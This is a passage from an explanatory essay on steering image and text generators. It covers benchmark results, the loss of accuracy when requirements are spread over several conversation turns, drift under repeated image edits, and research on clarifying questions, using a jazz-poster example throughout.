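Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) come closer to the reproduction task in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*. They gave four image models the 48 hardest of about 7,000 detailed descriptions that people had written of real photographs. One language model listed what each picture should contain, and another checked the generated pictures against that list. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, while Ideogram 3.0 and Hunyuan 3.0 scored 65.7 and 63.3.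 The top two models lost points mainly for wrong numbers of objects and distorted shapes. Given a description of a car-shaped mailbox, all four models wrote the address correctly, but only two made the mailbox look like a car.

Nano Banana Pro's scores of 84.8 here and 23.9 on *GenOlympiad* are compatible because Abdoli and colleagues award partial credit. Their study is small, comes from a company, and uses only AI systems as judges. It also checks the picture against the description rather than the photograph, so a detail the writer left out doesn't lower the model's score.

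None of these benchmarks tests people with a goal on a 2026 system, so they cannot show how much of the original steerability gap remains. They do suggest that part of it has shrunk, because current models carry out far more of what a prompt states. The share of prompts that describe the goal better than the resulting picture does should be lower than it was for DALL-E 3. Models still have the difficulty with counting and placement that Cheng and colleagues found, but in milder form. The part of the gap that comes from details participants left out probably remains, since following a prompt more closely does not supply them.

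The available evidence on language models is older. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested models much larger than those in *GenCtrl*, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, by asking them to change properties such as reading difficulty and formality. Some newer models within a family came closer to the requested level, but all still had severe side effects, meaning that changing one property also changed others without being asked. For example, an organiser who asks for a more formal invitation may get one that the children in the courtyard cannot read. More detailed instructions, numerical scales and statements of what to avoid helped only slightly.

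## Correcting the result over several turns

An organiser whose invitation has become too formal for the children will usually type another message. Corrections can supply details that a short prompt leaves out, and they let the organiser respond to an actual draft. But the system receives each new message together with the whole earlier conversation, and parts of that conversation can work against the correction.

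### One round of correction

In each round, the user compares the latest output with what they want and writes a correction. The system then produces a new output from the correction and the conversation so far, including its own earlier outputs.

Suppose the jazz prompt has produced a nightclub poster. The organiser's prompt left the setting open, so the system chose one. In the next turn, the nightclub is in the conversation history alongside the organiser's own words, and nothing marks it as a guess.

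Any of these steps can go wrong. An organiser studying the saxophonist may miss a changed digit in the address. People also tend to mention only what they want changed, so "make it warmer" leaves open what should stay the same. The system then has to work out which earlier messages still apply, and it may regenerate parts of the poster that nobody asked it to change. Even when people were copying a picture on their screen, their image was closer to it after four revisions only 62 per cent of the time. The language models in *GenCtrl* often overshot a request even when given exact feedback.

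### The same request in one message or several

Researchers can measure how much the conversation itself worsens a model's results by giving the model the same information either all at once or bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, querying databases, solving maths problems and summarising documents.

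In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. The first message of the split version asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the other facts one at a time, and the melting may come last. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will get three hours. Melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, so the right answer is five hours.

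A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, with ten runs per instruction in each format. The average score was about 90 per cent when the whole instruction came in one message and 65 per cent when the pieces were spread over several. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 39 per cent, is an average of relative losses across models and tasks. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance. Splitting the instructions therefore lost little information, and most of the drop came from spreading the pieces over several turns.

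A model's score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16 per cent on average. The models also became much less consistent. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points, so two conversations containing the same information could end very differently. In a test of two models, the gap was still around 30 points with the temperature set to zero.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the problem to early answers. In programming and maths, conversations in which the model first proposed a full solution during the first fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and it may carry those guesses into later versions. Solutions also grew during the conversation, and the final ones were 20 to 300 per cent longer than solutions to the same tasks given in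 a single message. The link between early answers and low scores is only a correlation, though. A model that waits has more information when it first answers, and models may guess early more often on harder problems.

Translation was an exception. Two models translated a document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, because the earlier translations stayed valid as new sentences arrived. Adding a telephone number to the jazz poster is a similar task, but moving the scene from a nightclub to a courtyard is more like the snowball problem because it affects the light, colours and people.

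All of this evidence comes from text tasks with fairly clear standards of success. Laban and colleagues did not test creative writing, and they say that the size of any loss there is unknown. The mechanism could well apply to stories, since a first draft contains even more guesses than a first attempt at a maths problem. But unlike a wrong number in a calculation, many of those guesses may be acceptable to the user.

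### Competing explanations

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between how users express their intent and how models interpret it. They split a model's performance into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

Here R is the response, C is the conversation so far, and the sum runs over the possible intents I. The first factor is how well the model carries out a known intent, and the second is how well it infers the intent. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models improve the first but cannot fix the second. When a user leaves something out, the model has to assume what an average user would want. A larger model may estimate this more accurately, but that doesn't help a user who wants something different. On this view, early guessing is reasonable, since training rewards helpfulness and a provisional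 answer usually seems more helpful than a refusal or a series of questions.

The argument holds for information the user never gave, such as a courtyard nobody mentioned. But it does not explain the drop in the split conversations, because the user had supplied every piece by the last turn, and models did well when they received the same pieces in one message.

The status of the earlier answers may remain unclear. The simulated users supplied the next fact without correcting wrong assumptions, and Liu and colleagues suggest that models often take this as approval. That is plausible, but better training could change this habit. They also cite a constant loss of about 60 per cent across models as evidence of a limit that scale cannot overcome, but this figure appears to be the share of performance that the models kept, which averages 61 per cent in Laban and colleagues' table.

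As a remedy, Liu and colleagues put a second language model, the Mediator, between the user and the model doing the work. The Mediator rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request. It follows rules that another program derives by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. The table gives average scores across programming, database queries, calls to other software and maths.

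| Model | One message | Several messages | Several messages with Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper lists 92.7 for GPT-5.2 in the first column, but its four task scores average 91.1.) The Mediator recovered about three fifths of the loss. A memory tool that stored facts about the user raised GPT-4o-mini only to 56.5, so forgetting is probably a small part of the problem. Under one of the derived rules, the Mediator collects details only from the user's messages and ignores the AI's replies. That rule is sensible for any conversation and has little to do with how a particular person expresses themselves. The results therefore fit the explanation from Laban and colleagues at least as well as the one from Liu and colleagues.

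Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took 2,973 finished conversations, kept the user's messages, and replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller comparison, replacing the replies with neutral text of the same length worked just as well, so the gain did not come simply from shortening the conversation.

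This gain is small compared with the loss from splitting the instructions, which ranged from 0.137 to 0.224 across the five models. But the average combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the replies turned 50.9 per cent of failures into successes and 14.7 per cent of successes into failures. Scores rose on tasks that involved calling other software and fell on programming tasks, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth building on. Some of the reversals may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 selected changes to single replies, 17 did not have the same kind of effect on all three runs.

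The harmful replies were also hard to locate. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7 per cent of the conversations, but most replacements made no difference. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to its effect, so a rule such as "forget everything except the last two replies" would discard useful drafts and keep some harmful replies.

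*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a third cause, that a conversation gives the model no indication of which messages matter most. Its method labels each earlier message with a relevance score before the final answer. This improved results for all nine combinations of model and task, by up to 37.7 per cent. The labels are crude, however. In a problem about dance classes, the method marked the question and the fact that the remaining students were in the hip-hop group as "uncertain", although the model needed both.

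These explanations overlap more than the papers suggest. An early guess enters the history, and a model may keep it because it cannot tell the guess from an instruction or gives it too much weight. Deleting the models' replies had a modest effect on average, and the models still did worse when the user's facts remained scattered across turns, which suggests that early guesses are only part of the explanation.

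### When the user changes their mind

Laban and colleagues' simulated user had a fixed goal and revealed it slowly. But wishes that form during the work also change. A designer's client, for example, may ask for red lettering, try blue, and go back to red. When a user does this, the system has to discard some of what they have said.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built such conversations backwards from a task with a known answer. They placed the task at the end and invented earlier requests that could have led to it. A user might first ask for a restaurant in New York, then change it to Brooklyn. Each conversation contained two new details, two revisions and two switches to a related task. GPT 5.5 solved 99.0 per cent of the maths problems when it received them directly and 80.5 per cent at the end of such a conversation. In programming, its score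 fell from 86 to 80 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 86 to 84. Three other models dropped to zero in programming, but at least one of them had used up its allowance of tool calls, so those zeros are poor evidence of how well a model follows changing requests.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, separated revisions from other kinds of conversation. In their example, a shopper needs the price of four bags, which is $300. In one version, the shopper suggests buying two bags and accepts the idea, so the answer becomes $150. In another, the shopper suggests the same thing but rejects it, so the answer is still $300. Another version adds two questions that clarify the number of bags without changing it. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks.

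| How the user gave the task | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7 |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4 |
| Spread out, with two clarifying questions | 51.0 |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9 |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4 |

Spreading the task out hurt results by far the most. But rejecting an idea hurt them more than accepting one, even though a rejected idea leaves the task unchanged. Among tasks that a model had solved without the proposal but failed after the user rejected it, 59.6 per cent of the failed answers contained the rejected content. Chen and colleagues describe this as treating what the user has mentioned as still in effect. An organiser who writes "Should we start at seven? No, keep it at eight" may get a poster with seven as the start time.

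The errors accumulated as users raised more ideas. In a test of four models, four rounds of proposing and rejecting a change lowered accuracy by 20.8 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points for four rounds of clarification. This matters for creative work because people consider and discard many options. However, the tasks all had one correct answer, and traces of a discarded idea may harm a story less than they harm a calculation.

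Current models differ a good deal. In programming, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 85 per cent in every kind of conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88 to 58 per cent when the user added two clarifying questions, but scored 88 per cent again when the user accepted a change. A model that does well in one kind of conversation may therefore do worse in another.

Training can narrow the gap. Chen and colleagues trained four models to answer at the end of a long conversation as they would have answered a single complete message, and average accuracy rose from 40.3 to 51.1 per cent. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports some improvement without retraining, using a program that keeps a list of the requirements currently in force and consults it before each answer. The average score on the paper's test rose from 0.367 to 0.467. If a user changed the start time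 on a poster from seven to eight, the list would contain only the new time.

### Repeated edits to a picture

An image system often regenerates the whole picture to change one part of it, so each correction can alter the rest, whereas a writer can copy an unchanged paragraph into the next draft. *Agent Banana* (2026) reports that areas meant to stay the same gradually take on the textures and style that the generator tends to produce, even when each version looks realistic. It calls this *prior-induced editing drift*.

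Small changes of this kind can add up because they all go in the same direction. Suppose the organiser has chosen a rough paper texture, and each edit moves it a tenth of the remaining way towards the smooth finish the model tends to produce. After eight edits, only 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent, of the original difference remains. The one-tenth figure is invented, but changes too slight to notice in one round can transform a picture over several. The organiser would miss this by comparing each version only with the previous one.

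Automatic measurements can also miss an image's drift from the original. *Agent Banana* reports that several editing systems' scores on a pixel-based measure of the unedited areas improved over successive edits. The paper suggests that repeated regeneration altered the whole image in ways that made the measured background changes look smaller, even as the picture moved further from the original.

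Other tests suggest that the problem can appear within a few rounds. Some editing methods first convert an existing picture back into the noise it could have come from, then generate it again with the change. In *Multi-turn Consistent Image Editing* (2025), most methods in one such family had significantly altered the picture's content by the fourth reconstruction. *MTEdit* (2026) found the same problem in more recent systems. After a series of eight edits, several models, including OmniGen2 and the FLUX series, had changed the picture substantially beyond what the instructions called for. Most models, including commercial ones, also lost visual quality over the series, with visible flaws in the sky, for example. *MTEdit* also presents its own model, which did better, so an independent comparison would be useful.

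Many published tests are too short to reveal this. *ACEdit* (2026) points out that three existing benchmarks chain only three to five edits, and it uses ten. It also checks whether the system carried out the requested edits, because a system that ignored every instruction would preserve the picture perfectly. If an edit is confined to one region, an application can protect the rest of the image by copying those pixels from the previous version. That works for correcting a misspelt name on the poster, but not for changing the scene from night to late afternoon, which affects every surface.

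Drift can also occur without a user, when one model makes a picture, another describes it, and the description becomes the next prompt. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) ran such loops with prompts and photographs of faces showing different emotions. The similarity between consecutive pictures was generally above 0.75 from the second round onwards, a sign, according to the paper, that the loop settles quickly. This doesn't establish how close later pictures stay to the first one.

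A stable result may still be wrong for the user. The limit on how closely a poster can reflect the organiser's wishes, I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;P), also applies to each step of such a loop. If Y₁ is the first picture, D₁ its description and Y₂ the second picture, and each model receives only the previous model's output, then:

I(X;Y₂) ≤ I(X;D₁) ≤ I(X;Y₁) ≤ I(X;P)

Each step can lose information about what the organiser wants but cannot add any. If the description omits the children sitting on the ground, they will appear in the next picture only if the image model happens to add them. An agent that keeps the original prompt and checks each picture against it loses less information, but it still learns nothing new about the organiser's wishes.

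### What people learn from the results

Users can also improve as they learn how a model responds and adjust their prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), using models that are now old. In December 2023, they had 1,893 people each make at least ten attempts to reproduce one of 15 pictures, using either DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3. The models treated every prompt separately, so only the participants could learn from earlier attempts.

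Participants with DALL-E 3 came closer to their pictures. To find out how much of this was due to the model, the researchers ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. With Q for the similarity to the target, the total gain splits into two parts:

[Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

The newer model alone accounted for 51 per cent of the gain. The other 49 per cent came from people adapting their prompts to suit it. People at all skill levels did this, mostly by trial and error. If the same holds for posters, an organiser who reuses last year's prompt on a better model may miss much of the improvement.

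A third group used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts, as the product normally did at the time. The participants didn't know about the rewriting, which erased 58 per cent of the gain from the better model. GPT-4 typically added detail or restructured the text without having seen the target picture, so some of what it added was probably wrong. Hidden changes also make it harder to learn from a result. Rewriting did help in *GenOlympiad*, where the original prompts were already complete.

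Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple model of how much effort to put into a prompt. The quality of the result is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort. If each unit of effort costs k, the best amount is:

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

The resulting quality is 1 − k/(θs). They conclude that a better model encourages users to put in more effort, but by their formula this is true only while quality is below about 63 per cent of the maximum. Above that, a better model gives users reason to put in less effort, because a rough prompt already achieves most of the possible quality. The 49 per cent figure from 2023 may therefore be too high for current models, at least for simple pictures.

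### When to start again

Laban and colleagues recommend that users who are getting nowhere start a new conversation with all their requirements in one prompt. Their results support this for the kinds of task they tested. GPT-4o averaged 59.1 per cent on four tasks when it received the instructions one piece at a time. The average rose to 65.3 per cent when every turn repeated the earlier pieces, and to 76.6 per cent when a message at the end of the conversation restated them all. When a single message listed all the pieces from the start, the average was 90.9 per cent.

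The new prompt should state only what the user wants now. Chen and colleagues found that even within a single message, a proposal followed by its rejection reduced accuracy from 91.7 to 84.2 per cent. The organiser should write "The concert starts at eight" and leave out the discussion of seven. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate the requirements, which saves work. The result is worth reading before use, since the model may list the nightclub, which it added itself, as one of the organiser's requirements.

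For pictures, the findings on drift suggest going back to the last version that was right and making the remaining changes in as few edits as possible. The image studies did not test this advice. One drawback is that models are more likely to miss a requirement when a prompt contains many. Two or three edits with a few related changes each may be a reasonable compromise. The organiser should compare the result with the original version as well as the latest one.

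Restarting is unnecessary for a change that affects nothing else, such as correcting the spelling of "Friday". It is also too early while the organiser is still choosing between a photograph and a drawing, since the drafts help with that choice. The fall in programming scores without earlier replies suggests that those replies can contain good work. An organiser who likes the headline from the third draft will need to paste it into the new prompt, because the new conversation will not include it.

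## Asking the user before making the work

Later messages may not fully remove a wrong guess once it is in a draft, so a system may do better to ask before it makes anything. If the system had asked about the setting, the organiser could have answered "in the courtyard" in two seconds. But a poster involves dozens of open decisions, more than most people would want to answer questions about, so the system has to choose which ones to ask about.

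### What a question is worth

In decision theory, the *value of information* of a question is the improvement in the expected result that its answer makes possible. Pranav M R and colleagues use a formula that, with slightly simpler notation, looks like this:

V(q) = E_a[ max_y E[U(y) | a] ] − max_y E[U(y)]

Here U(y) is how useful output y would be to the user, a is the answer to question q, and E is an average over whatever the system doesn't know. The last term is the best result the system can expect if it starts work without asking. The term before it is the best result it can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give.

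The formula is simpler for a single detail. Suppose getting the detail right adds w to the result's usefulness, getting it wrong adds nothing, and the system guesses right with probability p. The expected gain is pw without asking and w after an accurate answer, so the question is worth w(1 − p).

For the family at breakfast in the furniture catalogue, two possible questions compare as follows, with invented numbers:

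| Detail | Worth | Chance of guessing right | Gain from asking | Gain minus a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood of the table | 0.6 | 30% | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Food on the plates | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | −0.05 |

In the method from *Value of Information* (2026), the system subtracts a fixed penalty from each question's value and asks the question with the highest net value. It starts work when no question has a positive net value. In this example, the system asks about the wood and guesses the food.

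This rule considers one question at a time, so it can make the system stop asking too soon. Suppose the system doesn't know whether the picture is for a furniture catalogue or a cookery magazine, and considers both equally likely. It could ask about five details of the furniture and five of the food. Each question gains 0.15 if it concerns the part that matters and 0.02 if it doesn't, so the average gain is 0.085. With a penalty of 0.1 for each question asked, none seems worthwhile. But if the system first asks what the picture is for, it can then ask only the five relevant questions, each with a net gain of 0.05. Their total is 0.25, or 0.15 after subtracting the penalty for the first question. The first answer is valuable because it tells the system what to ask next, even if it doesn't change the picture by itself.

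### When a correction is cheaper

Many systems ask whichever question would most reduce their uncertainty, and keep asking until it falls below a threshold. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) instead have the assistant estimate how much each answer would improve the result. The difference matters when an uncertain detail is trivial, such as the number of crumbs on the breakfast table. In a test of planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences, their method satisfied those preferences 13 to 15 per cent better than a model trained to ask questions, and it asked a fifth as many questions.

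By the same method, asking was not always efficient when users could easily correct the assistant after it acted. In the catalogue example, suppose a correction always works and takes the user 0.1 units of effort, the same as a question. The user has to correct a guess about the wood seven times out of ten, so guessing takes 0.07 units on average and asking always takes 0.1, which means the system should guess. If a correction takes 0.2 units because the user also has to check that nothing else in the picture has changed, the average for guessing rises to 0.14 and asking is better. Image systems tend to alter things nobody mentioned, which is therefore a reason to ask first. The chance that the user won't notice the mistake is another.

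### Training a model to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a larger experiment to see whether Qwen3-8B, the small language model that had guessed 14.8 per cent of the details missing from a request, could learn to ask for missing details. Training it with people would have required far too many conversations, so another language model played the user. This simulated user had the complete description of a photograph and was instructed to answer only what the assistant asked.

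One request in the test set describes a yellow caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a nearby light pole. The eight hidden details include the horse and buggy shown on the sign, the blue sky and a tree. During training, the assistant asked one question for each hidden detail and then wrote a full description for an image model. A further language model checked this description with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a tree present in the scene?" With k hidden details, the reward was:

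r = (hidden details found in the description) / k

The assistant attempted each request 32 times. Training made the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. A detail that was easy to guess from the request raised the score of nearly every attempt, so an attempt scored above average mainly by asking better questions.

On the 78 test requests, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the hidden details when it could ask as many questions as there were details, and the trained model recovered 78.2 per cent. Without questions, the trained model recovered only 13.6 per cent, about the same as before training, so it had not become better at guessing.

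Some of the gain came from asking for more at once, and one long question can take as much effort to answer as two short ones. In these tests, the trained models' questions were on average between 22 and 37 words longer than the untrained model's. An audit found that 31 per cent of the answers to the trained model revealed two or more hidden details. The simulated user volunteered only 1 per cent of the details it revealed, so nearly all of them came in response to questions.

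The trained model was worse at deciding when it had asked enough. In another test, it could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details and stop at any point, but it tended to stop too early. Across two trained versions and two kinds of simulated user, recovery was 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points lower than with a fixed number of questions. Training had always fixed the number of questions in advance, so the model had not been trained to decide when to stop.

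The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might lose patience at any moment, hoping it would ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users and a fixed limit, this version recovered 65.9 per cent of the details, slightly less than the 69.1 per cent for the version trained with patient users.

### What happened with real people

In the human study, 76 people each did three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to reproduce it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The system then made a single picture.

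| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in image similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one made from the participant's first prompt. The trained model's questions improved the picture nearly twice as much in less time, although participants read and wrote more words. The model's advantage was statistically clear when people answered three to five questions and absent when they answered one or none, as expected if the questions caused it.

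The gains were small on a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1. This may be because participants started with long prompts (the median was 74 words). A single-sentence prompt leaves out more details that questions could recover, but the study didn't test this. Participants also weren't asked how satisfied they were with the pictures.

Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner with the trained model because they felt they had told it enough. Longer questions may also have tired them. Participants decided when to stop, so the study does not show whether the model can judge for itself when to stop. Its most useful finding for ordinary prompting may be that people left out details of a photograph while it was on their screen, and that good questions could recover some of them.

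### Showing what the system assumes

A question reveals only one gap at a time. Hahn and colleagues built agents that also display their current assumptions in a *belief graph*, a diagram of the things that may appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them. Each item has a probability and an importance score. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 9 per cent chance that the food is American and a 35 per cent chance that a fork appears. The user can edit any of this. For the jazz poster, an organiser who saw "setting: nightclub" could change it to a courtyard before the agent made a first draft.

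The probabilities in the graph are estimates from the language model that writes the prompt, not the image model's own odds, so a fork listed at 35 per cent may appear in nearly every picture. Editing the graph still helps, because the agent writes its next prompt from the edited version.

Hahn and colleagues compared three agents that chose questions in different ways. The first multiplied each item's importance by its entropy and asked about the item with the highest score. The second gave the belief graph to a language model and let it write the question. The third gave the language model only the conversation and four principles: don't repeat yourself, reduce uncertainty, stay relevant, and make the question easy to answer. Each agent asked a simulated user 15 questions about a target picture. People then ranked the resulting pictures, along with one made without any questions, by how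 close they were to the target.

| How the system chose its questions | Ranked closest on 30 design scenes (%) |
|---|---|
| No questions | 8.2 |
| Importance times entropy | 11.3 |
| Language model with the belief graph | 26.9 |
| Language model with four principles | 53.6 |

The best agent therefore did not use the belief graph to choose its questions. The formula depends on good estimates, and the first agent sometimes asked about things the user had already mentioned, such as whether the picture should contain a cake. The second agent relied too heavily on importance scores that could be wrong. The graph may still be useful as a display.

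Asking questions first had a smaller advantage in the rankings for ordinary photographs. On the COCO dataset, the picture made without questions ranked first 17 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if all four systems were equally good.

Hahn and colleagues state in the abstract of their conference version that at least 90 per cent of people found the agents and their belief graphs helpful. This claim comes from a survey in which 143 regular users of image generators rated how likely the proposed features were to help them. For clarifying questions, 91 per cent gave one of the three positive answers, but almost a third of all respondents chose the weakest, "could help". For the two kinds of graph, 88 and 86 per cent gave a positive answer. The survey is good evidence that people want such features, but weaker evidence that the features work.

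### Questions with pictures as answers

Someone who cannot name a style may still recognise it. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks the user questions and offers pictures as the answers. Someone who asks for "an app icon for hiking" might first choose between a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail, and then between colour schemes. The system makes the pictures for each question with the same seed and settings and changes only the feature in question, so that other differences, such as layout, don't affect the choice. It adds each choice to a list of requirements, which the user can edit, and then turns the list into a prompt.

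Like Hahn and colleagues' first agent, the system picks the next question by multiplying importance by entropy. This only approximates the value of information. A detail with an importance of 0.6 and two equally likely options has one bit of entropy and scores 0.6. A detail with an importance of 0.3 and eight equally likely options has three bits and scores 0.9, so the system asks about it first. But a correct answer gains 0.30 for the first detail and only about 0.26 for the second. A longer list of options raises the score through entropy even when a wrong guess does no more harm.

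Wen and colleagues tested 29 professional design tasks with simulated users and compared the final pictures with reference images, using a similarity measure called DINOv2. The original prompts scored 0.471 and automatically improved prompts 0.513. Asking visual questions raised the score to 0.596 when a language model chose them freely and to 0.613 when they were chosen by the formula, so most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. For posters, the score rose from 0.319 to 0.586 on DINOv2 but only from 0.545 to 0.592 on DreamSim, so the size of the improvement depends on the measure.

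They also ran a study with 128 people who came up with their own ideas for a poster, logo, room or other design. Half wrote and revised prompts, and half answered visual questions. Those who answered questions gave the system 21.84 points out of 28, compared with 18.23 for prompting. The paper reports this as a 19.8 per cent improvement in "alignment". The questionnaire was based on the three parts of the gulf of envisioning, plus an overall rating, so it measured both how close the picture came to people's ideas and how well they felt the system helped them imagine and direct the result. The groups did not differ significantly on a standard workload questionnaire, though that doesn't establish that the effort was equal.

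### Whether systems notice what is missing

These systems were all built to ask questions, but an ordinary language model first has to notice that a request is incomplete. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, found that whether it notices depends heavily on the kind of gap. GPT-4.1-mini declined to answer 94.6 per cent of school maths problems with missing information, but it never declined programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. It solved 33.9 per cent of those tasks, compared with 77.0 per cent when the descriptions were complete.

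The system can finish the poster without knowing about the courtyard, much as it can write a program that runs but doesn't do what the user wanted. Nothing forces it to ask, as a missing number in a calculation would. Generating several drafts is not a reliable check either, because they may all contain the same wrong assumption.

The researchers also tried two programs that automatically improve prompts. On the programming tasks, the better one raised the score only from 33.9 to 37.8 per cent. On the maths problems, the other reduced refusals from 94.6 to 15.8 per cent, but accuracy stayed at about 1 per cent, so the model mostly replaced refusals with wrong answers. Richter and colleagues conclude that the missing information has to come from the user. This is almost logically necessary for a task with one right answer, but in creative work a default may happen to suit the user.

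Their own remedy was a checklist of what users need to specify for a task, such as whether a function should preserve the order of a list. A program drew it up by analysing solved examples. With the checklist in its system prompt, the model asked a simulated user for whatever was missing. After ten turns, this had improved results by about 33 percentage points on programming tasks and 14 on maths problems. A similar list for event posters might include the place, the time, the price and how far away people will be when they read the poster. The study covered only maths, medicine and programming, and did not test the checklists with real users.

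### Signals inside the model

A model can answer a question even when its internal state contains clear evidence that something is missing. Researchers look for such evidence with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the numbers that a neural network computes while processing a text. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six language models to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They scored the probes on a scale where 1 means that the probe always ranks an unanswerable question above an answerable one, and 0.5 is chance. On questions like those they were trained on, the probes averaged between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model. Probes trained on one collection of maths problems scored between 0.77 and 0.97 on another.

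The researchers also created 423 conversations in which the user revealed one requirement at a time, and these were harder to judge. Probes trained on single questions classified the information as complete too early in 74 to 98 per cent of the conversations, typically by one or two turns. A system that relied on these probes would stop asking too soon, as Pranav M R and colleagues' model did. Probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the user's words scored 0.91, so the internal signal may add little to the text.

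The researchers used these newer probes to decide when four of the models should ask a question. Between 74 and 88 per cent of the questions came when information was missing, compared with 55 to 58 per cent for questions asked at random moments. But final results improved significantly for only two of the four models, got worse for one and did not change significantly for the other. Repeating all the user's messages before the final answer worked better for two models. Knowing exactly when information was missing would have raised the success rate by at most 8 percentage points over the probe.

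Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how models use the answers they receive. This fits the earlier evidence that models do worse when facts arrive over several turns, and it may explain why questions help so much in image generation. The image systems all collect the answers into one new prompt, so the image model receives a complete request instead of a conversation. But the probe study used fairly small models and text tasks with checkable answers, and nobody has run the same test on requests for posters.

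### The limits of asking

Every question takes the user's time, and an assistant can sometimes find the answer elsewhere. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats this as a trade-off, because searching leaves the user free to help with something else. The concert's address may be on the organiser's website, but the user's preference for a drawing over a photograph probably isn't written down anywhere.

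Questions that are easy to answer also tend to reveal less. A choice among five options supplies at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, while a free answer can supply much more. Hahn and colleagues' most successful agent asked more open and complicated questions, which were harder to answer, and the training in Pranav M R and colleagues' experiment also led to longer answers. Visual options spare users the effort of describing what they want, but some of Wen and colleagues' participants felt constrained by them, and others wanted to skip a question or go back.

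A list of options can also influence the user's answer. If the system offers the jazz organiser a nightclub, a concert hall and a street corner, those options reflect its own defaults. The organiser may choose the street corner because it is closest to the courtyard they have in mind, and never mention the courtyard. In Wen and colleagues' study, people chose one of the suggested options in more than 95 per cent of their answers, and 46 of the 64 participants never used "Other". The suggestions may have been good, or typing an alternative may have been too much trouble.

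One participant began with a 21-word description of a bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six rounds of pictures, the prompt had grown to 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and a strip of lights under the bed. Wen and colleagues see this as a preference forming through comparison. The system could also have supplied the preference, since the study didn't check whether other options would have led to a different but equally satisfying room.

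The value-of-information formula assumes that the user's wishes are already fixed. But an organiser who has never thought about typefaces can still pick one from a list, and the system will then treat a casual choice as a firm requirement. Offering "no preference" as an answer would help. In the audit of Pranav M R and colleagues' simulated user, 15 per cent of its answers to the trained model expressed no preference.

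## Directing by example, sketch and selection

A system that asks questions saves the organiser from thinking of everything, but they still have to give most of the answers in words. Someone who can't name a typeface or describe a pose may be able to point to an old poster, draw a stick figure or pick the best of eight drafts.

### What a drawing or a choice can settle

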